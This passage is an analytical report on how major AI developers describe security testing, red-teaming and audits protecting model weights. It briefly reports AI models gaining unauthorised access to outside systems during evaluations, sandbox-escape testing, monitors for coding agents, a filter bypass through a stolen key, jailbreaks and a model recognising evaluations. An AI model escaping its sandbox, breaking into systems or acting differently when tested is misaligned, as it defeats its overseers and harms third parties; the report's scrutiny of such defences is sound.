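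Version 3.0 does give outsiders other roles. Outside reviewers may comment on the risk reports, and about once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specified that this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a risk report appeared on time without checking whether the network was secure. The risk reports must describe the company's security measures and discuss how effective they are, so test results would naturally belong there.

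### Controls and results in the risk reports

In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls for securing model weights. Several limit who can reach the weights. A second employee must approve access, only authorised devices can log in, staff identify themselves with hardware keys, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls limit what an intruder could do next. Anthropic separates its networks from one another, restricts where weights can be stored, and rejects sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. It also limits how fast data can leave. Since a model's weights take up several terabytes, a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. The remaining two controls are a list of approved software for employees' devices and a central system that looks for suspicious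 activity.

According to the appendix, Anthropic had also "attempted to broadly align" its programme with three standards: SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. This is a weaker claim than in May 2025, when Anthropic reported that it held certifications or attestations for all three, though it may only be a change in wording.

The appendix doesn't mention any outside test. It describes its controls specifically enough that an employee could show the list was wrong, for example if privileged accounts stayed logged in all day. But only a test or a real attack can show whether the controls work as intended.

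Another appendix to the same report gives the number of attacks tested, their sources and how many succeeded, whereas the appendix on weight security has no comparable figures. The tests covered an AI supervisor that Anthropic uses to look for misaligned actions by its staff's coding agents. Anthropic reported that the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack scenarios, all 37 simple attacks that UK AISI supplied, and 98% of 46 attacks from researchers connected with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It also disclosed the unflattering result that when staff approve an agent's commands by hand, even a simple attempt to make a command look relevant may get past them.

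In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the company found errors in its "training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes" while developing the model. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but it judged that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, it corrected its description of a red-teaming exercise to make clear that the exercise had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. In the May 2025 claim, testers probe "our infrastructure", which could also mean either one component or the whole.

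The next risk report, from August 2026, covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It includes a detailed account of a security failure, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological weapons content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or breached the core networks.

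This account covers what the flaw was, who used it, what they reached and how quickly the company closed it. The claims about penetration testing give no comparable detail. The episode illustrates why the interval between tests matters, because a periodic test can easily miss a flaw that exists for only a few weeks. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the testing was poor.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the August report that offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the event, "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage on sensitive clusters". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) cites this sentence as a sign of gaps in coverage. Such gaps are also relevant to testing, because defenders are less likely to notice a red team where they don't monitor activity.

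### The hardening effort of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its infrastructure. Anthropic published it after incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, but most of the work had begun earlier. In early April, the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason was that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The ASL-3 standard excludes some groups that fit this description.

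Anthropic listed six results. The right-hand column explains what each should achieve.

| Measure | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | Reaching the weights by taking over a single account |
| Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default | Sending stolen weights out of the company |
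| Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate | Posing as a legitimate service once inside |
| Anthropic retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services | Getting in by a neglected route, or moving between systems through a service they share |
| The environments in which its programs run have tighter isolation | Escaping from one program's environment into the rest of the system |
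| More machines record unexpected behaviour as it happens | Working unnoticed |

Anthropic set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default in 2026, which implies that at least some of them hadn't done so before. This fits the company's description of its limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" in May 2025. Reducing standing access also shrinks the group of sophisticated insiders, although the post doesn't give numbers.

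Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. A company that cared little about security would be unlikely to divert so many engineers from its products, so the reassignment is better evidence of commitment than an adjective like "world-class". It is weaker evidence that the work succeeded, because Anthropic set the exit criteria itself and didn't publish them.

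The post doesn't mention an outside penetration test. It mostly describes attacks by Anthropic's own models, which the company has used since developing Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models train and take tests. After the incidents, Anthropic also had unreleased models try to escape the software that separates these environments from the rest of the system. Automated monitors searched the records of recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tools, they found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

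Models are useful testers because they can attack a sandbox far more often than a hired firm can. But Anthropic chooses the models' targets and reads their results, so their work can't replace an independent test.

Anthropic publishes its goals for the coming year, with redactions, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. As of 19 October 2026, it aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It had just added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own, and for the security of its computing platforms. It had also built small prototypes of how its staff might work under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes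 had not focused on the physical security that these environments would need.

One completed goal on the Roadmap, "World-class internal red-teaming", concerned jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the archive of the Roadmap. Readers could easily mistake it for an infrastructure test because its title resembles the phrase "world-class penetration testers" from 2025. The company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with participants in its bug bounties. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system matched or beat the best human submission every time. It needed one or two days for work that had taken people weeks or months. Anthropic had defined success in advance, and it published the score.

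### Anthropic's answers to the seven questions

The table includes grades for the May 2025 claim about outside testers and the sandbox checks that Anthropic described in August 2026. It omits METR's attack on some of Anthropic's monitoring systems because those systems monitor AI agents rather than protect model weights.

| Question | Outside testers (May 2025) | Anthropic's own sandbox checks (August 2026) |
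|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Generic ("our infrastructure and product") | Specific (sandboxes for internal evaluations) |
| Who were they? | Generic ("world-class penetration testers") | Specific (Anthropic, with automated monitors and its own models) |
| When, and how often? | Generic ("regularly") | Specific (the month after the incidents it disclosed on 30 July) |
| What attacker did they imitate? | Absent | Specific (a model that tries to leave its sandbox) |
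| What did they find? | Absent for the attacks; generic for the design audits ("important suggestions") | Specific (no escapes to forbidden outside resources, but various misconfigurations) |
| What did the company fix? | Generic (a "defined process") | Generic ("actively working to address these") |
| Who can confirm it? | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic lists the attackers its standard should stop more precisely than it describes anything else about its security, but it never says which of them the outside testers imitated. The fourth answer about outside testers is therefore not "specific". Anthropic's claim would be true whether a firm spent a week imitating an amateur hacker or three months imitating a criminal syndicate, but only the longer exercise would provide much evidence of whether Anthropic met its own standard.

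## OpenAI's claims, and its promise to summarise findings publicly

OpenAI has been more forthcoming than Anthropic. It has named a firm that attacks its infrastructure to test its security, and it has promised to publish summaries of its security audit findings. Whether it has kept that promise depends largely on what counts as a summary.

### "Internal and external penetration testing"

In February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI reported on the promises it had made at earlier summits. Its report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, listed "internal and external penetration testing" and a bug bounty among the ways the company protected its training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets", meaning research know-how.

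Security specialists often call a penetration test "external" if it starts from the internet and "internal" if it starts inside the company's network, as though an intruder had already got in. OpenAI's own staff could run both kinds, so the claim could be true even if no outside firm took part. Most readers, however, would take "external" to mean that outsiders did some of the testing.

Most of the outsiders described under "External Testing" in the update test models. They include METR, Apollo Research and OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts who look for risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Press coverage can also be unclear about what is being tested. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI planned to hire "red teaming organizations to test systems". The article was about stopping criminals from using OpenAI's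 models for cyberattacks, so "systems" probably meant the models and their safeguards, not the company's network.

### SpecterOps and the value of a name

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), a post published on 26 March, OpenAI announced a partnership with the security firm SpecterOps to test its defences through "realistic simulated attacks across our infrastructure, including corporate, cloud and production environments". OpenAI described the assessments as continuous and said they also improved its ability to detect attacks, which makes them security red-team exercises and not just penetration tests.

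The corporate environment holds things like staff email and accounts, and the production environment runs ChatGPT and other products. OpenAI didn't list the research environment, where it trains new models, although the cloud systems may include it. This gap is important for anyone worried about stolen weights, because an unreleased model's weights are in the research environment before they reach any product. OpenAI also didn't say what SpecterOps found, or whether it tried to reach the weights.

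Naming the firm is still useful, because readers can look up what it has published. In April 2026, SpecterOps (2026) wrote that it had years of experience with red teams and defenders at large enterprises and government agencies, "including OpenAI itself". This supports OpenAI's statement that the two companies work together, though it doesn't describe any particular test. Readers can't check Anthropic's reference to "world-class penetration testers" in the same way, because Anthropic hasn't said who they are. A named firm can also object publicly if a client exaggerates its work, unless its contract prevents this.

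Readers can also judge whether the firm suits the job. SpecterOps makes BloodHound, a tool that maps how an attacker could move through a network towards its most valuable systems. That speciality would make the firm well placed to test whether an attacker could reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account.

Knowing the firm's name also lets readers find its other ties to OpenAI. SpecterOps made its remark while announcing that it had joined Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced hacking skills. Two months later its chief technology officer described, in *SpecterOps and OpenAI* (Atkinson, 2026), how the firm was building OpenAI's capabilities into its own services and technology. The two companies had already been working together in 2025 on training material to improve the skills of OpenAI's models.

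These ties don't clearly make SpecterOps a dependent tester by NIST's definition, because they don't involve building or running the network it attacks. But a firm that uses OpenAI's models in its own products has a commercial reason not to embarrass OpenAI. There is no evidence that SpecterOps softened a finding, though its criticism of OpenAI, if it ever published any, would deserve more trust than its praise.

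Readers can't tell how well the defences held from the name of the testing firm, because a badly protected company can hire an excellent firm, which might then get into everything it attacks.

In its March post, OpenAI also raised the top reward in its bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, for exceptional critical findings. The bounty covers OpenAI's infrastructure as well as its products, unlike Anthropic's bounty on its filters.

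### A questionnaire produces an interval

OpenAI gave a firmer answer about timing in April 2025, when it completed a questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative whose reports the OECD publishes. One question was how often the company reviews its security measures. OpenAI's published answers, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), state that an independent third party audits those measures, including its vulnerability management, at least once a year.

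Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check its claim of "at least once a year", but that claim applies to an audit, not a simulated attack. In the same report, OpenAI repeated its claim about SpecterOps and again called the work continuous. In an answer about testing models, it added, without committing to any, that red team assessments "may also be carried out periodically" or after changes to infrastructure or code.

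### The promise in Appendix C.3

OpenAI released the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April, the same day as the questionnaire. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

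Appendix C.3 lists the security practices that OpenAI will require for High models. They include penetration testing as part of its engineering, red-team exercises against "corporate, research, and product systems", and regular checks of its controls by third-party auditors. The red-team exercises cover research systems, which the list in the March post leaves out, but OpenAI doesn't say that outsiders must carry them out.

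In the appendix, OpenAI also promises to ensure that "security findings, remediation efforts, and key metrics from internal and independent audits" are periodically shared inside the company and "summarized publicly". If OpenAI did this thoroughly, readers would learn what its auditors found and what the company fixed. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required only that Anthropic share findings with its own management.

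OpenAI may not be bound by the promise. The appendix's title begins with "Illustrative", and OpenAI warns in the introduction that its safeguards are not "a definitive or comprehensive list". OpenAI could argue that publishing a summary was only an example of what it might do.

The rest of the framework makes this argument hard to accept. C.3 begins its list with "We will require the following practices for High capability models", whereas the other two parts of the appendix, on misuse and misaligned models, present their safeguards as "possible examples". The framework's main table also refers to C.3 and requires "security controls meeting High standard" for a High rating in any of the three categories. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise treats security controls as triggered by a High rating in biology or chemistry.

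OpenAI would have a better case for reading the promise narrowly, because it promised to summarise *audits*, and C.3 lists red-team exercises under a separate heading. On that reading, it could publish its auditors' findings and keep everything from SpecterOps confidential.

### When the promise took effect

The promise applies once OpenAI has a High model. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when it released it in July 2025. It deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the later GPT-5.6 Sol was also High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has therefore had more than a year to publish at least one summary.

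GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, but the framework contains no list of security practices for Critical models. OpenAI had instead committed to halt further development until it had specified some. In early August, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating, it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the new controls, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and better encryption of model weights, but does not include publishing audit findings. OpenAI presumably regards these controls as additions to C.3, since it would be odd for the company's duty to publish to lapse when a model is more dangerous.

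### What OpenAI has published

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had tested the security of its research systems. The testing followed a July incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments.

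The target is specific, and it is the one missing from the March 2025 list. But OpenAI didn't say whether the attackers were its own staff, an outside firm or its models, and it gave no results. It listed improvements, such as removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges, but didn't say whether the red-teaming had prompted them. The main aim was to stop models from getting out, although some of the barriers would also hinder someone trying to steal weights.

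The pause slowed OpenAI in its competition to release models, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. This suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show whether the new defences work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) would be a natural place for a summary of the findings. Its section on internal deployment reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and tightened access to them, but gives no results from any attempt to steal them. On its security disclosure page, OpenAI invites outsiders to report flaws to the company, which is different from publishing its own findings.

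The closest match to the promise is OpenAI's 2026 web page *The defender's window is closing*, about an internal security sprint held before the one OpenAI announced with Cathedral in November. It describes how more than 250 people used the company's latest models to find and fix vulnerabilities in hundreds of its systems. The models searched code for suspected flaws, tried to reproduce them in isolated copies of the software and wrote patches.

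OpenAI published several figures from this work:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | 53 |
| Findings that duplicated another finding | 37% |
| Findings that OpenAI reproduced in running software | 19.5% |
| False positives after that check | 0.81% |
| Fixes that OpenAI later had to reverse | 0.53% |

It also admitted that follow-up checks had found that some patches its engineers had approved were not running on its machines. This admission is useful because counting approved patches would have overstated progress.

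Most of the figures measure how efficiently OpenAI processes reports of flaws. This fits its stated priorities. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings that humans then have to validate. But OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, which a reader needs to judge how secure the company is. The last row of the table allows only a minimum estimate. One reversal in 187 fixes would be 0.53%, so OpenAI must have made at least 187 fixes, but the same percentage would fit 20,000. OpenAI also doesn't reveal how many serious flaws remained open, or whether any of them offered a route to the weights.

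### Has OpenAI kept the promise?

OpenAI promised to summarise findings from "internal *and* independent audits" publicly and "periodically". On a lenient reading, the sprint page could count as a public summary, since it covers findings, fixes and metrics from an internal review. But OpenAI's own staff and models carried out the sprint, so it was not an independent audit, and a single page would be at best a first instalment.

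OpenAI's August and September 2026 posts about Astra's security don't summarise an independent audit either. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because a summary could be in another model's system card or on the trust portal where the company offers security documents to customers. But OpenAI gave "ongoing commitment and accountability" as the purpose of publishing, and a summary would do little for accountability if readers of its main safety announcements never came across it. OpenAI could settle the question by linking to any summary it has published.

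A certificate would not fulfil OpenAI's promise to summarise findings publicly, because it doesn't show what the auditor found or what the company fixed. A bug bounty wouldn't fulfil it either, unless OpenAI reported what it had learned from the submissions.

OpenAI could keep this promise properly with just a short paragraph once or twice a year. An invented example might read: "In the year to June 2026, outside testers tried and failed three times to reach model weights. They and our auditors reported 41 flaws, four of them critical. We fixed the critical flaws within nine days and 35 of the others, and two remain open." An attacker could not learn from this where the remaining flaws were. But if OpenAI reported that testers had reached the weights, or that 30 flaws were still open, outsiders would have good reason to ask it for an explanation.

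### The wording of 2026

OpenAI described its security testing again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The entry, labelled "Security assurance", is two sentences long.

| | Appendix C.3 (April 2025) | Security assurance entry (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | A requirement for High models | A description of current practice |
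| Systems to attack | "Corporate, research, and product systems" | Not stated |
| Outside checks | Third-party auditors, "regularly" | "Internal and external assessments", with no interval |
| Methods | Penetration testing, red-teaming, audits, bug bounties | Penetration testing, red-teaming, vulnerability scanning, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, vulnerability disclosure programmes |
| Publication | Findings, fixes and metrics "summarized publicly" | Not mentioned |

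The newer wording is better in one respect. OpenAI states that it currently validates its controls by these methods, so the claim would be false if the company had stopped red-teaming. The same chapter lists model weights among the assets its security programme protects.

The newer wording is weaker in other respects. OpenAI lists red-teaming, penetration testing and formal audits together as "internal and external assessments", without saying which are internal and which are external. The sentence would still be true if OpenAI's own employees did all the red-teaming and penetration testing, and an accounting firm did the SOC 2 audit. OpenAI doesn't mention SpecterOps, and in a separate chapter it says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts on systemic risk.

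The 2025 promise still stands. When OpenAI announced the 2026 document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But OpenAI designates the 2026 document as its official framework under California's law, and that document doesn't contain the promise. Someone who wanted to hold the company to a public summary would have to rely on the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

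### A revision in progress

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its voluntary Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI wrote that it intended "to involve external organizations and share more of what we learn", but it didn't specify whether those organisations would attack its infrastructure, evaluate its models or comment on drafts.

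The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices concern structured safety documentation, which OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI does not yet treat this as a requirement. Safety cases would need evidence from security tests, so the revision could lead to fuller reporting. It could also drop expectations about testing, as Anthropic's version 3.0 did with independent testing when it moved from listed controls to arguments about risk. Readers can compare the revision with the April 2025 text by checking whether it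 keeps the words "summarized publicly".

### OpenAI's answers to the seven questions

The table includes grades for the March 2025 claim about SpecterOps, the May 2026 entry on security assurance, and the internal sprint. It leaves out CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which was a test of a product.

| Question | SpecterOps (March 2025) | Security assurance entry (May 2026) | Internal sprint (2026) |
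|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Specific ("corporate, cloud and production environments") | Generic ("security controls") | Generic ("hundreds of systems") |
| Who were they? | Specific (SpecterOps) | Generic ("internal and external assessments") | Specific (OpenAI's staff and models) |
| When, and how often? | Generic ("continuous") | Absent | Generic ("recent") |
| What attacker did they imitate? | Generic ("sophisticated threats") | Absent | Generic (attackers who use AI agents) |
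| What did they find? | Generic ("vulnerabilities") | Absent | Specific, but with no total |
| What did the company fix? | Absent | Absent | Specific for the first day (53 issues) |
| Who can confirm it? | Specific (SpecterOps, which has mentioned its work with OpenAI) | Absent | Absent |

The first grade for SpecterOps is borderline. Someone who knew that the firm had never tested the production environment could disprove the claim, but nearly every technology company has the same three environments, and OpenAI didn't say which parts of them the firm attacked.

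OpenAI has named SpecterOps as an outside tester but has not published the firm's results. It has also published results from a sprint that had no outside tester. A few figures from SpecterOps' work would be more useful to readers than either disclosure, because the firm could contradict them if they were wrong.

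## Claims by Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI write less about security tests in their safety documents than OpenAI does. They tend to cite one of RAND's security levels, a recognised standard or a set of good practices, without saying whether anyone outside the company has tried to break into their systems.

### What it means to be "aligned with" a level

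Each of RAND's security levels combines a goal with a list of measures. The goal of SL2 is to stop professional hackers, and its measures include hiring outside penetration testers. A company that adopts only the goal can decide how to reach it and does not have to hire the testers.

In a footnote, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's security levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's "security goals and principles" rather than with RAND's concrete measures. Applying level 2 to a model therefore does not commit Google to the outside penetration test on RAND's list.

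This reading is fair to RAND, which warned that its lists were not a compliance regime, and it makes sense for most of the measures. A company with its own data centres and chips may know a better way to protect a server than the one RAND suggests. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has met a goal. It can sincerely aim to stop professional hackers and fail, and they would learn of the failure only after a break-in or a published test. If the company adopted RAND's measures, outsiders could at least ask which accredited firm did the test and when.

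### Google: from "red-team tests" to Security Level 2+

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It had its own five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0, called "Status quo", consisted of industry-standard controls such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control, secure software development and "red-team tests". The higher levels, which Google matched roughly to RAND's levels 3 to 5, restricted who could access the weights. At the highest level, people would generally have no access to them. Google mentioned no further security testing at the higher levels.

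In 2024, Google treated red-team tests as something any competent company does, like requiring two-factor authentication for employee logins. It did not say who ran the tests or what they targeted.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, mentions security testing in two places. In the first, Google states that its "security infrastructure" is "subject to penetration testing and other kinds of assessments", and that it continually improves the infrastructure based on the results. This claim about current practice would be false if Google had stopped testing, but it would still be true if Google's own employees did all the testing or never tested the systems that hold Gemini's weights. Google doesn't otherwise explain how it will judge whether its security measures work, but it devotes more than a page to the review process for its safeguards against misuse, which includes a written safety case for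 the most dangerous models.

The second mention is in the definition of a new grade, Security Level 2+, which takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These measures "may include, for example", background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and "advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries". The adversaries include advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay inside a network for a long time. Google could skip this demanding exercise, since the measures only "may include" it, and the definition doesn't specify that outsiders would take part.

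Google's Level 2+ covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3 but does not include SL3's outside red team. Google says only that the extra measures address the risk from these attackers, which is a weaker claim than saying that the measures would stop them.

It is also unclear when Google has to apply Level 2+. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, but Google only recommends a security level for each. It recommends Level 2+ for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and Level 4 for models that could replace whole research teams. Google can accept a model with less security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar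 models to the same level.

Google's framework would let it give a future Gemini model poor security, even if the model could help amateurs build a chemical weapon, as long as a competitor had already released an equally capable model with equally poor security. Google argues that better protection for Gemini would prevent little harm in this case, because a thief could steal the other model instead. The argument may be correct, but a reader who learns that a model has crossed a threshold can't conclude that Google has applied Level 2+, let alone that anyone has tested it.

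Summaries can make the framework sound firmer than it is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, says that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks", but Google uses the word "recommend". The reviewer is right that the standard has risen, since earlier versions recommended only SL2 for these risks. The review also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google says it may involve outside parties as needed, but doesn't say when it would do so or what it would show them.

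### A claim in a forum comment

The most concrete statement about Google's red-teaming comes from an online discussion of the 2024 framework. A critic complained that Google wrote mostly about which developers could access the weights and neglected other protections. One of the framework's authors replied that Google had left out many of the measures in RAND's interim report because it already had them in place. These included two measures from RAND's level 3, a programme against insider threats and advanced red-teaming. The author added that they didn't personally know the details.

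This comment deserves some weight because the commenter worked on the framework, was writing for readers who included knowledgeable critics, and referred to an identifiable item on a published list. A false answer would have been embarrassing. It is also quite plausible that a company of Google's size and experience has a skilled red team.

But it is unclear from the comment whether the team attacked the systems that hold model weights, or whether any of its members came from outside Google. The disclaimer in it suggests second-hand knowledge. A forum comment also doesn't bind Google, so the company could end its advanced red-teaming without breaking a promise or having to correct the comment.

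If the comment was accurate, it is strange that two years later Google listed advanced red-teaming only among measures that Level 2+ "may include". One possible reason is legal caution. The GovAI review points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators but Google apparently has not, so Google may want to avoid firm statements in its only framework. Google could also have meant something more ambitious in 2026 than the comment's author did in 2024. A statement in the next version that Google already runs such exercises against the systems that store its weights would be much more useful than the comment.

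### Microsoft's conditional red team

Microsoft makes the most relevant promise of the five, because it concerns the theft of weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same name, sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. A model is high-risk if, for example, it would meaningfully help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive cyberattacks. The framework's "examples of requirements" for high-risk models include "advanced security red teaming, using third parties where appropriate". The red team should reasonably simulate attackers "seeking to steal the model weights".

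A penetration test of Microsoft's email servers would not satisfy this wording. Microsoft also says the security of a high-risk model should withstand most cybercrime groups and insider threats. This again resembles RAND's SL3, but Microsoft decides when outside testers are appropriate, so it could run every exercise with its own staff.

The red-teaming requirement applies only after Microsoft has rated a model high-risk. Less dangerous models get "robust baseline security protection", but Microsoft doesn't say that this includes red-teaming. For critical models, it promises the highest level of safeguards, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but it admits that the necessary security practices still need work.

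Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders in evaluating Microsoft's models. Microsoft promises to disclose how far outsiders were involved, where applicable, but makes no such promise about the security red team. It does promise to publish each model's risk classification and to summarise its security measures in the documentation. If Microsoft announces a high-risk model, readers can check whether the documentation mentions a red team and who was on it.

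Microsoft also refers to RAND's levels as a "benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't name a level. A company that uses the scale as a guide could be at SL1 or SL4, so readers learn almost nothing about Microsoft's defences from the reference.

### xAI's claim that its security was sufficient

xAI made a bolder claim than any of its competitors. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) wrote that its security standards were "sufficient" to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its "critical model information". xAI was claiming that its security was already good enough, while Google described a goal and Microsoft a future exercise. The claim would be false if one determined criminal gang could have stolen the weights. xAI gave no evidence for it and didn't mention any test.

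Two weeks later, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called the claim "not credible" and criticized xAI for neither justifying it nor mentioning plans for future security. It argued that few technology companies are that secure and that even Google doesn't claim to be. It suggested that xAI could let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, publish redacted penetration test results, or at least explain why it believed the claim.

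AI Lab Watch also pointed to two incidents. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and its chatbot, Grok. The following week, Musk said that an engineer had downloaded and stolen xAI's entire code repository.

The first incident is poor evidence about the weights, because a company can handle chat records carelessly and still guard its models well. The second is more serious because, as AI Lab Watch noted, a motivated outsider can bribe or threaten an employee, so a company that can't stop an insider can't stop every non-state actor either. xAI may have protected its weights better than its code, since they are different files and may be under different controls. But the burden of proof was on xAI. If Musk's account was accurate, one employee could take some of the company's most valuable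 information, and xAI had offered no reason to think the weights were safer.

xAI had not replied when AI Lab Watch republished the post a week after it first appeared. In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated the claim word for word in the renamed *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It added that its practices included encrypting the weights, limiting access according to employees' roles and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. These are reasonable precautions, but plenty of companies that take them still suffer break-ins. The only "external red teams" in the document are possible readers: xAI wrote that it might give them unredacted versions of its publications.

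The version of 30 June 2026 no longer contains the claim. xAI (2026) now promises to maintain a "documented Security Goal" that identifies which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and to review it at least once a year. xAI is therefore aiming higher than before but giving less assurance about its security. It also states that it has based its security standards on NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for organisations that hold sensitive American government information, and that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support these standards.

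xAI doesn't mention penetration testing or any other simulated attack in the document's section on security. Elsewhere it lists "red-teaming and internal testing" as a way to discover critical incidents, but that passage is about AI safety incidents in general, and the red-teaming xAI describes in the rest of the document targets its models.

Dropping the claim was more candid if xAI couldn't support it, but it also left outsiders with less to check. A theft by criminals would have disproved the 2025 claim but not the 2026 wording, which describes a goal that the company could fail to meet.

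### Meta's assumption that nobody has the weights

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a new version of Meta's safety framework. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a high-risk model requires stricter access controls for its weights and protections against tampering and theft. For a critical model, whose theft would do the most damage, Meta promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta also promises that the report it publishes with each model will outline how it secures the weights.

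The first such report under the new framework was for Muse Spark, a model that Meta rated high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards. Meta fulfils the promise with half a page on security practices in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). It keeps a central inventory of its weights, gives each saved copy a sensitivity score, limits who can read or change them, monitors for theft and gathers intelligence about possible attackers. None of these practices is a test, and the "internal and external investigations" mentioned in the passage are, in context, investigations of attackers.

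The same report covers outside tests of the model at length. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. An external red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its product before launch. Meta was evidently willing to publish unwelcome findings from outsiders when they concerned the model's behaviour.

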